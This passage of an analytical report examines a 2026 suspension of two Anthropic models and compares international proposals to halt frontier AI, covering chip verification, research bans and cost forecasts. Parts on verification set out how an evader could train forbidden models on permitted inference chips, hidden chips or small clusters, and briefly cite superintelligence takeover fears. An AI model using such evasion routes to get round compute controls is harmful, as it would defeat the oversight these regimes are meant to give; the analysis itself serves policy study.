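However, the measure could easily miss a real loss. These developers already got about 93 percent of their pull requests accepted before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers accepted their own 95 percent of the time. Acceptance therefore shows that a developer considered the work finished, but it doesn't measure the work's quality or how long it took to write. The users opened 5.0 pull requests per day during the suspension, up from 4.8 before the release, but Hua had no reliable comparison group. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days,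 so few people could have come to depend on it.

Most of these users had a close substitute. During the suspension, about three-quarters of their Claude-assisted pull requests named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 solved 69.2 percent of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and Fable 5 solved 80.0 percent. The gap may have been smaller for business work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored Fable 5 at 88.0 percent on a set of business cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model that was already available, at 88.4 percent. Italians had fewer alternatives when they lost access to ChatGPT in 2023.

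After Fable 5 returned, it accounted for only 27 percent of the same users' Claude-assisted work in the first half of July. People try a new model heavily in its first days, and Anthropic had also made Fable 5 less convenient, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean that users had not missed it much. Subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and then had to pay with credits. The new filter that Anthropic trained after the order also blocked more harmless programming requests. Nobody has measured this lasting effect of the settlement.

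#### Claims without measurements

Legion told the court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that a company cannot regain the competitive ground it loses during a suspension. This argument is hard to accept for a model that had been public for three days, particularly since Legion's competitors lost it too. Legion would have had a stronger case if Anthropic had managed to sort users by nationality, because some of Legion's programmers are Canadians working in Canada. Competitors with only American staff would then have kept Fable 5 while those programmers lost it.

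Nobody has published a figure for the revenue Anthropic lost. The company had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks before the order but was still privately held, so there was no share price to follow. Investors had valued it at more than $900 billion, and nobody has measured whether the order changed that valuation. Customers who moved to Opus 4.8 were still paying Anthropic. Hua's figures on model use cover only work marked as done with Claude, so they don't measure how many customers left for OpenAI or open models. Companies also had to find every place where their software called the two models, a compliance cost that nobody has added up.

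The most serious loss may have been to people who defend computer systems, because, according to Anthropic, nothing matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. The exemption of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners. Nobody has counted the flaws that went unrepaired in the meantime. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that allied governments and businesses lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings, so they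 think the danger of depending on American models lies mainly in the future.

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, warns in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that strict controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) made that case for India two days after the order. These are predictions and opinions, and there is no count of customers or governments that switched. Most countries could not train their own frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that they keep open models as a fallback, and Chinese companies now make the leading open models.

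Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies, since it may have reflected a real security concern. That view of the motive is reasonable, but a European hospital or bank choosing a supplier will also consider that its access to an American model could end in one evening, whatever the reason.

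## What an international halt would cover and how it would be enforced

The June order took effect within hours because one company held the weights of both models and obeyed. An international halt would have to bind developers in every country with enough chips, including governments that might cheat. It also couldn't name the models it covers, because nobody has trained them yet. Instead, it would have to describe what developers may not do and give inspectors a way to check compliance.

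Three proposals take different approaches to an international halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods could wipe out humanity, would cap training compute and restrict research. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would have the United States and China supervise each other's AI work under a deal it calls Plan A. In October 2026, a group that includes three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a "hardwired pause," under which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models.

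### What each proposal forbids

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets the most detailed limits. It would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training Llama 3.3, QwQ-32B or DeepSeek's R1 again would be illegal. Developers would need permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for smaller ones. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

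The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the compute limits serve as the definition. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

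AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents Plan A as a story, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The economist Gan summarises the terms in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The countries make their deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when models match top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and developers train models only in audited data centres. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group wants the growth AI could bring, but thinks the world has to avoid the risks first.

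In Mint, the Berkeley professors describe a hardwired pause in which factories would switch to chips that can run approved models quickly but can't practically train new frontier ones. Governments would retire the old chips as the new ones became plentiful.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prohibition | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Training outside audited data centres, and frontier progress from 2035 to 2040 | Making chips that can train frontier models |
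| Algorithm research | Banned or monitored if it advances general-purpose AI | Open to both sides, who may agree to ban parts of it | No ban proposed |
| Who decides a doubtful case | A technical body, with vetoes for the United States and China | The governments, by bargaining | No body named |
| Useful work most affected | New general-purpose models and better AI chips | Trade secrets, then new models during the pause | Any work that needs new chips for training |

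### Which chips can train a model

An H100 can both train and run a model. Training needs abilities that running a model does not, such as changing the weights and exchanging results quickly with thousands of other chips, and a designer can leave some of these out of a chip. Mint's clearest example is a chip with one approved model's design and weights built into its circuits. It can't change those weights, so an inspector who knows the chip's design can classify it without a speed limit.

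Other designs are harder to classify, because whether a chip can "practically" train a model is a matter of degree. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the links between chips so that a data centre can run models but not train them, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster links. The American rule of 2022 also relied on link speed, but DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s, which complied with it. That rule's limit was high, so a far lower one might work.

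Chips that can only run models could still help someone train one. In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at problems can take most of the computation. Someone evading the halt could generate those attempts on permitted chips and use a small stock of older chips to update the weights. Chips built around a single approved model would be less useful for this because they couldn't run the new model, though the evader could still train the new model on the approved model's outputs.

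Scher and colleagues avoid the problem of distinguishing AI chips from other chips by counting total computing power. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, in one place or networked together, would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the requirement would affect hardly any private individuals. The limit is about a 47th of the one in the American rule of November 2026 on remote access, and it covers every supercomputer, including those that forecast the weather. Their owners could keep using them, but would have to convince inspectors that nobody was training a forbidden model.

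### Which research to forbid

A cap on compute doesn't stop developers from getting more out of each operation. The MIRI draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

1. Methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computation it needs.
2. Methods of training across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or of evading the compute thresholds.
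3. Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international research division would classify some AI research as "controlled" and some as "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled research, and would have to stop people from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

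The items about chips are fairly clear, although they would also stop designers from cutting the electricity that AI uses. The item about training methods depends on what "significantly" and "dramatically" mean, and a researcher often can't know in advance whether a project will be covered, a difficulty that McGinnis raised in 2010. For example, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017 mainly for machine translation, which looks like a particular application. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

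Scher and colleagues address this partly with a whitelist. Developers could use only training methods approved by the technical body in runs above 10^22 FLOP, so new methods would be banned by default. The whitelist is deliberately over-inclusive, and it is easier to enforce than a list of banned methods. Nobody would routinely check the methods used in smaller runs, where a researcher could still make an important discovery.

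Inspectors would have to monitor people to enforce the research ban. The draft proposes interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics, so the ban would work best while progress depends on a small group with access to large computers.

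In the United States, a ban on publication would also raise a constitutional problem. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen worked it out independently. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. Researchers challenging the ban could also cite a judge's 1996 ruling that treated encryption code as speech.

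Under Plan A, the two governments would mostly watch research instead of banning it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares four options: publishing all research to the other side, publishing it with redactions, keeping algorithms secret, and banning research that needs a lot of compute. It recommends full transparency, although in the scenario the countries go about six months of 2029 without large-scale AI research. Full transparency lets each side, and the public, judge whether the other's models are safe. But developers can no longer keep their algorithms secret, so anybody with hidden chips can use the best methods.

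The hardwired pause would not ban algorithm research. The professors who proposed it expect a shortage of suitable chips to hold developers back, but they acknowledge that better training methods would make cheating easier to hide.

### Who settles a doubtful case

Suppose a French laboratory wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP to translate legal documents. Under the MIRI draft, it would submit its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the data centre. The technical body could also pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Requiring both countries' approval fits the draft's aim of erring on the side of caution, but it gives each superpower a veto over medium-sized AI projects in every member country.

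The head of the technical body could lower a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries accepted it. If they disagreed, the old threshold would stay in place, and the models it allowed would become more capable as training became more efficient.

Under Plan A, the governments would settle doubtful cases by negotiation. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the hope that each country will see the other's research, notice what is frightening and agree to stop doing it. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that this is less an agreement than a channel for informed use of force. In the scenario, the leaders threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to ban a practice if the United States does too, and their regulators work out the details. The world ends up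 banning whatever most countries, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe. The objection is fair, since a developer couldn't tell in advance what would be legal. But the negotiators would be judging actual research, whereas treaty drafters have to guess at methods that nobody has invented.

The Mint article doesn't say who would approve the models that go into the new chips. Whoever did would probably decide which companies' products the world used for years, and the professors themselves warn that developers could become "privileged monopolists" without regulation.

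### The useful work each would stop

All three proposals would leave existing AI models in use and delay better general-purpose ones. They differ more in how they would affect specialised work.

A weather-forecasting model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would violate the MIRI cap, though nobody considers it a takeover risk. The technical body could exempt it, as it could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Exemptions help large projects that can wait for officials to decide, but a small company with an unusual idea might not apply at all, just as many encryption vendors gave up after informal talks with officials in the 1990s.

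The hardwired pause would affect specialised work by limiting the supply of training-capable chips. A hospital group that wants to train a model to read scans needs these chips, as does an online shop that regularly retrains its recommendation system. Both could use old chips until governments retired them. The professors suggest "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work, though these would suit a physics laboratory better than an online shop.

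Hardwired chips would also make mistakes hard to correct. After the June order, Anthropic trained a better filter for Fable 5 and deployed it within weeks. If somebody found a dangerous flaw in a model built into millions of chips, its developer could add a separate filter, but couldn't retrain the model without replacing the chips.

Plan A would stop the least before 2035, because developers could keep training in audited data centres. The AI Futures Project has also proposed a blunter rule for the United States alone. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their compute for running models. This rule is short and needs no list of forbidden methods, but it would also stop harmless training, and the project regards it as a stopgap.

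### Can inspectors find the chips?

Opponents of a halt say that a government couldn't tell whether its rivals were cheating. Supporters reply that chip production is highly concentrated and that large training runs are hard to hide.

There is strong evidence that only a few companies can produce advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that two or three companies dominate the memory used with them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint, and needs mirrors from a single German company. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the sensitive goods nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers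 each, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. However, China is building its own supply chain and could presumably do so faster if it feared losing access to everyone else's.

Controlling new chips would not account for those already sold. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly through the records of Nvidia and TSMC. The missing 1.5 percent would be 150,000 chips for every 10 million H100s in the world. Those 150,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about eight days if they ran at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The planners disagreed about secret projects, and *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about them. Smugglers have also moved large numbers of chips past the existing American controls, which have far fewer inspectors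 than a treaty would provide.

An evader would still have to run those chips somewhere. Scher and colleagues say data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find because of their size and electricity use. They think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. Supporters are therefore right that large runs are hard to hide, but the MIRI cap also forbids much smaller ones. At the same speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and 100 would take about four months.

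Inspectors also have to find out what declared chips are doing. The planned tools include cameras, power meters and on-chip devices. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions of these devices to take two to five years to develop, and until then would station inspectors at data centres or have the chips switched off. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology Plan A needs will take one to two years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) considers verification workable in some areas but expects severe political resistance to detailed checks on mobile devices such as weapons. A halt on training avoids that problem because inspectors would not need to check drones, but they would still need some access to military data centres.

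If inspectors caught a violation, members of MIRI's proposed agreement could impose sanctions and, if those failed, disable the data centres involved. Members would not supply AI chips to countries outside the agreement. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments could monitor all the relevant facilities with little effect on consumer hardware. Whether they could depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs.

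#### What happens as training gets cheaper

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies this estimate to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train when a halt begins. It assumes H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed and that chips do not improve.

| Years into the halt | Compute needed (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
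|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 3.2 years | 200 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 130 days | 22 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days | 2.5 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.6 days | 100 days |

After six years, someone with the largest cluster exempt from inspection could train the model in about three months. The more capable models that a halt is meant to prevent would take longer. But even a model that needs 10^28 FLOP at the start of the halt would take only about 160 days to train on 1,000 H100s six years later. Inspectors might not find a cluster of that size.

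This is why Scher and colleagues insist on restricting research, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Gains in training efficiency are also a serious problem for the hardwired pause, which its supporters say could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly those gains come. At the rate in the table, ten years of gains would cut the computation needed to train a model by a factor of about 59,000. A model that first took 10^28 FLOP could then be trained in four months on 16 H100s.

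Efficiency gains would probably slow during a halt, since companies have made them while spending enormous sums on experiments, many of which need large computers. Nobody knows how much they would slow. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or better ways of training across scattered computers, would weaken the case for controlling AI through chips. The reply about concentrated supply is convincing for the first few years of a halt, and for longer only if efficiency gains slow down a lot.

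### Why the burden of enforcement grows

Cheaper training also increases the number of people inspectors have to worry about. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models this for governments trying to keep a dangerous capability away from people they don't trust. Each potential user compares the value of having the capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated it at the frontier, the cost of copying it falls as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more people find it worth having.

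In a hypothetical case, reproducing a model costs $900 million, and five organisations would pay that much. If the cost falls to a third each year, it is $100 million after two years, when 40 organisations might pay, and $11 million after four years, when 300 might. If governments spend $2 million a year monitoring each organisation, their annual bill rises from $10 million to $600 million over the four years. That is more than three times the American export-control office's entire 2024 budget.

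Sytsma finds that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The steps of the model suggest roughly these three:

1. The cost of acquiring the capability keeps falling, so more people want it.
2. Their number exceeds what governments are willing to tolerate.
3. Stopping the rest costs more than governments can sustain.

In the example, governments that could tolerate 250 organisations having the model would have to stop only 50. They could also prevent the third condition from being met by choosing methods whose cost grows slowly. Watching a few chip factories costs about the same whether 40 organisations or 300 want the chips, but the cost of investigating organisations separately rises with their number. Sytsma concludes that export controls and limits on cloud computing delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently.

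He recommends using that time to protect whatever else a person needs to cause harm with the capability, which for a biological weapon might be the laboratory materials. The advice works less well against MIRI's main fear, an AI that acts on its own, because there may be no scarce ingredient to guard. The model also assumes that somebody has already demonstrated the capability, which a halt is supposed to prevent. Preventing the demonstration should slow the spread of knowledge, but improvements in chips and algorithms would still make the first attempt cheaper.

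### How long a pause between two rivals could last

Sytsma's framework concerns a growing number of potential users. Gan's model, published in November 2026, has only two players, a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, how long both would choose to keep a pause depends on how much time each has to respond if the other cheats.

**The follower catches up by two routes.** It does its own research, and it learns from the leader:

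**follower's monthly progress = its own research + 10.6 percent of the gap in capability**

At first, the follower makes 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as the gap narrows, so it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap.

**Compute keeps growing during the pause.** Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. While both countries comply, neither uses the extra compute to improve its models, and the gap between them stays the same. But the later the follower starts cheating, the more compute it has and the faster it can catch up. It would need 12 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

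Gan assigns both countries the same payoffs: 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for an open race, and 3.2 for successful cheating. A country that waits while its rival races ahead gets 0.6, so once it discovers cheating, it prefers to restart its own programme and accept the 1.0 from an open race.

**Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive.** If a cheat has a 32 percent chance of being caught in time, its expected payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for complying. Inspectors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of catching it. But when the follower can catch up sooner, inspectors have less time and need a higher detection rate to keep the same 32 percent chance. The required rate is 0.383 divided by the number of months available, which is 0.032 detections a month at the start, or one every 31 months on average, and 0.067 a month after two years.

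Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from avoiding a race, so the agreement is worth joining only if monitoring costs that country 1.5 or less. In the main example, monitoring costs 27 times the monthly rate of detection. The table shows the cost to each country of enough monitoring to deter the follower.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | At half the main cost | At the main cost | At double the main cost |
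|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 2.91 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 3.60 |

Under the main cost assumption, the price of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for them. The agreement never starts if monitoring costs twice as much, and cooperation lasts until at least month 31.8 if it costs half as much. From then on, a country that cheated would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted at month 36, when Gan's pause is due to end.

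#### How much rests on the assumptions

These dates depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and says that no evidence guides the values countries are assumed to place on survival and strategic control. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's own judgments. Small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9 if the leader needs two months to restart, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and at the main monitoring cost the agreement never starts.

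The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first after the scheduled restart. If only reaching that stage first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating. The model's monitoring cost also includes only resources, so a general who fears that inspectors will learn military secrets might reject an agreement that he should accept according to the model.

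The general mechanism, that inspectors have to become quicker if the means of cheating improve while the rules stay the same, is more believable than the dates. Plan A's pause would last five years, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the main example, and would start with models at the level of top human experts. *AI breakout time* argues that pausing at a higher capability level leaves less time to react, because better models help researchers build the next ones faster. Research transparency might lower the cost of monitoring, but it would also make the two countries more alike, which shortens the response time in Gan's model.

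Gan finds that the countries can extend the agreement by changing its terms. If both commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, restraint becomes more valuable and cooperation lasts to month 25.5. They could also stop the growth in compute, since that growth shortens the response time in the model. The hardwired pause would do this for training-capable chips, and the MIRI draft would let the United States and China limit how many AI chips factories make each year. But more efficient algorithms would have much the same effect as extra chips, and of the three proposals only the MIRI draft includes a general ban on the research that produces them.

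## Estimates of what a halt or slowdown would cost

Governments that agreed to a halt would have to pay for inspectors, but the halt itself would probably cost far more. No country has stopped frontier AI development, so every figure for that cost is a forecast. The forecasts also measure different things, as estimates of lost encryption sales did in the 1990s.

| What the forecast measures | What it compares | What it depends on most |
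|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Prices just before and just after a two-year halt | How much growth investors already expected from AI |
| Output | An economy with assistive AI and one with AI that replaces workers | How cheaply computing power turns into AI workers |
| The lead over China | The American lead with and without a slowdown | How much Chinese developers gain by following American ones |
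| Lower risk | What people would pay to avoid a risk of death, and the cost of avoiding it | How far a halt would reduce the risk |

### Share prices

An investor who owns AI shares made one detailed forecast to find out how a halt would affect them. In this scenario, an international agency imposes a two-year halt at the start of 2028. AI progress slows by a factor of five, and spending on training falls by 90 percent. Developers use some of the spare chips to run existing models, which makes those models cheaper. When training resumes in 2030, regulation holds progress to half the rate it would otherwise have reached.

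The investor forecasts that the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, would fall 27.8 percent at once and still be down 17.6 percent a year later.

| Companies | Value before the halt | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Large cloud and internet companies | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier AI developers | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
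| Makers of AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| All others | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

The investor also changed one assumption at a time and recalculated the immediate fall in the index.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | −22.5% | −27.8% | −31.8% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new frontier training | −22.2% | −27.8% | −31.2% |
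| How strict regulation is after the halt | −24.5% | −27.8% | −30.3% |
| How fast computing power would grow | −24.1% | −27.8% | −30.8% |
| Length of the halt (one, two or four years) | −27.5% | −27.8% | −29.6% |
| How many tasks are still easy for AI to take over | −27.1% | −27.8% | −28.4% |

The length of the halt makes little difference, since a four-year halt lowers the index by only 2.1 points more than a one-year halt. The first two assumptions matter much more. The index falls by 18.9 percent if both are set low and by 35.9 percent if both are set high. In this forecast, investors are mostly reacting to the loss of future gains that share prices already reflected.

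The investor assumes that without a halt, yearly economic growth would gradually rise to 30 percent by 2040. If growth rose in a straight line from 3 percent in 2027, the economy would be about eight times as large in 2040 as in 2027, compared with about one and a half times as large if growth stayed at 3 percent. The investor describes the 30 percent as a guess at what markets will believe in 2028. If markets expect less growth by then, a halt would make share prices fall less.

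The results also include an impossible figure, an "implied" loss of $839.51 trillion in the market value of AI companies. That is nearly 12 times what all the companies were worth before the halt, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. It is also 42 times the $20.02 trillion immediate loss in the investor's own table. The error probably comes from multiplying the investor's estimate of AI revenue forgone through 2040, $111.93 trillion in present value, by 7.5. Investors often value a company at several times one year's revenue, but applying such a multiple to 13 years of revenue counts the same money many times over.

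Even an accurate forecast of share prices would not measure lost output, because prices also depend on interest rates. The investor expects rates in 2029 to be about 11 percent without any regulation of AI and 7 percent with a halt, because AI companies would no longer be borrowing so heavily. A share that pays $10 a year forever is worth about $91 at 11 percent and $143 at 7 percent, even if the company produces the same amount. In the forecast, shares of companies outside AI fall at first, largely because of frightened investors and forced sales, but lower rates help them recover almost completely within a year.

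Share prices can also understate the loss. Suppose a new model would have prevented $100 million worth of illness a year and earned its developer $2 million in profit. Shareholders lose only the $2 million. Patients bear the rest of the loss, which doesn't appear in any stock index.

### Growth with assistive and autonomous AI

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, directly estimates output in two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps people work but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can do any job at least as well as a person, including research, and companies can make as many copies as their computers will run. New ideas drive growth in both economies, and more researchers produce more ideas. Population limits the number of researchers in Tool World but not in Agent World, where companies can add AI researchers.

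Sytsma ran the model many times with different assumptions. Agent World's annual growth was an average of 3.8 percentage points higher than Tool World's, with a median difference of 2.6. The average is higher than the median because a few simulations produced explosive growth. By 2045, economies in which AI made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce were growing at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World. Tool World grew faster in about 2 percent of simulations, when AI workers were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

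The same few simulations affect the study's estimate that Agent World's economy would be about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. If Tool World grew by 2 percent a year, a constant gap of 3.8 percentage points would make Agent World's economy only 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and a gap of 2.6 points about 1.7 times as large. The median gap is therefore a better guide to an ordinary outcome, but a government worried about missing explosive growth has reason to look at the average.

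Sytsma calls the results an upper bound because Agent World assumes developers make autonomous AI safe and deploy it successfully, without major transition costs. RAND paid for the study partly with gifts from Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and others who also fund work on AI risk, and it says donors did not influence the findings.

This also compares two permanent states, and a temporary halt would cost less. Sytsma's Agent World, RAND's optimistic scenario, grows by an average of only 4 to 6 percent a year, far below the 30 percent that the investor thinks markets will expect. Anyone who used the investor's rate to argue against a halt would be assuming growth several times faster than that scenario's average.

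### When a delay becomes a permanent loss

A two-year halt might leave the economy on the same growth path, two years behind. The gap at any moment would then equal the growth the economy would have had over the previous two years without the halt. At 3 percent annual growth, the delayed economy is 5.7 percent smaller than it would have been. At 30 percent, it is 41 percent smaller. If growth later returns to 3 percent, the gap shrinks to 5.7 percent. But if the halt leads to permanently slower growth, the gap keeps widening.

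The investor's forecast combines both kinds of loss. The table compares it with a simple delay, in which AI revenue stays at its 2027 level for two years and then follows the original path.

| Yearly AI revenue | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | $3.8 trillion | $32.4 trillion | $200.6 trillion |
| Simple two-year delay | $1.5 trillion | $14.3 trillion | $100.9 trillion |
| Investor's forecast with a halt | $1.7 trillion | $7.4 trillion | $26.0 trillion |

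Before discounting, the revenue lost over the 13 years from 2028 is about $543 trillion in the investor's forecast and $342 trillion under the simple delay. More than a third of the supposed cost of the halt therefore comes from slower growth afterward. A government could avoid that part by lifting the restrictions completely, though it might have good reasons not to.

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a growth model that helps explain what a halt would stop. In the model, companies invest in chips and better algorithms, which increase "effective compute", or computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. The amount used in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and the amount left for running models determines how many AI workers can do them. More automation raises output, and companies reinvest some of it in AI.

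In GATE, each tenfold increase in effective training compute lets AI do the same additional share of tasks, from the point where automation takes off to the point where it is complete. Suppose those points are 10^28 and 10^34 effective operations, and AI can do no tasks before the first. Each tenfold increase then adds a sixth of all tasks. If a halt begins when the largest training run has reached 10^30 effective operations, AI can do a third of all tasks.

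The effect of a halt depends on what it covers. Erdil and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result roughly every year. Under a cap on raw compute alone, effective compute would still grow tenfold every 3.3 years, and the share of tasks automated would rise by about five percentage points a year. If governments also stopped research on algorithms, that share would stay at a third. In both cases companies could build more chips and run more AI workers, but tasks that only people can do would increasingly limit output.

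Users of GATE can cap the size of training runs and compare the results. Erdil and colleagues note that such models often predict that growth levels off once AI can do every task. If growth levels off at a modest rate, a delay eventually costs little, but if it levels off at 30 percent, the 41 percent gap remains. GATE leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, so it may underestimate the cost of a halt. It also omits shortages of training data, which could slow AI even without a halt.

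A halt can also delay progress by less than its own length. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI developer over the 18 months from the first AI that fully automates programming to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The developer's computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. Under Gan's formula, a one-year pause at the start delays the finish by only about five months, because the developer resumes with four times as much computing power. But chipmakers might not keep expanding during a halt, especially if their shares had lost half their value. Some supporters of a halt would also see such rapid catching up as dangerous.

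### Do existing models hold years of unused gains?

Supporters of a halt often say that people have barely begun to use the models they have. During a halt, companies could still build better software around existing models, adapt them to particular jobs, run them more cheaply and reorganise work. If those gains would take years to achieve, a halt might cost little in the meantime.

A halt could still be expensive even if the claim is true. People would also get most of those gains without a halt, so the gains belong on both sides of the comparison. They reduce the cost of a halt only if companies would be too slow to use better models anyway. Suppose a firm needs four years to reorganise around today's models and gains 2 percent in output each year. If new models would not speed this up, a two-year halt costs the firm nothing during those years. If the firm would have adopted each new model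 straight away, its loss grows with every release it misses.

The spare computing power could benefit customers, though. In Gan's model, the developer uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers and most of the rest for research. The value of its services rises with the square root of the compute that serves customers. If a pause let the developer use all its compute to serve customers, the services would immediately become about 49 percent more valuable. By Gan's formulas, customers would receive more value each month than under full-speed development for about 13 months. After that, they would receive less because they would be missing out on better models.

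This supports the claim for roughly the first year, but only if customers can use twice as many chips straight away and chips bought for training are good at running models. It also leaves none of the compute for safety research, which is the main reason many people want a pause.

RAND's figures suggest a smaller gain. Sytsma finds that assistive AI adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, or 1 percent of output over five years. If existing models are mostly assistive, they might still add to growth for years, but the total gain would be small. However, some already write software or carry out long tasks with little supervision, so they fall somewhere between the kinds of AI in the two hypothetical economies.

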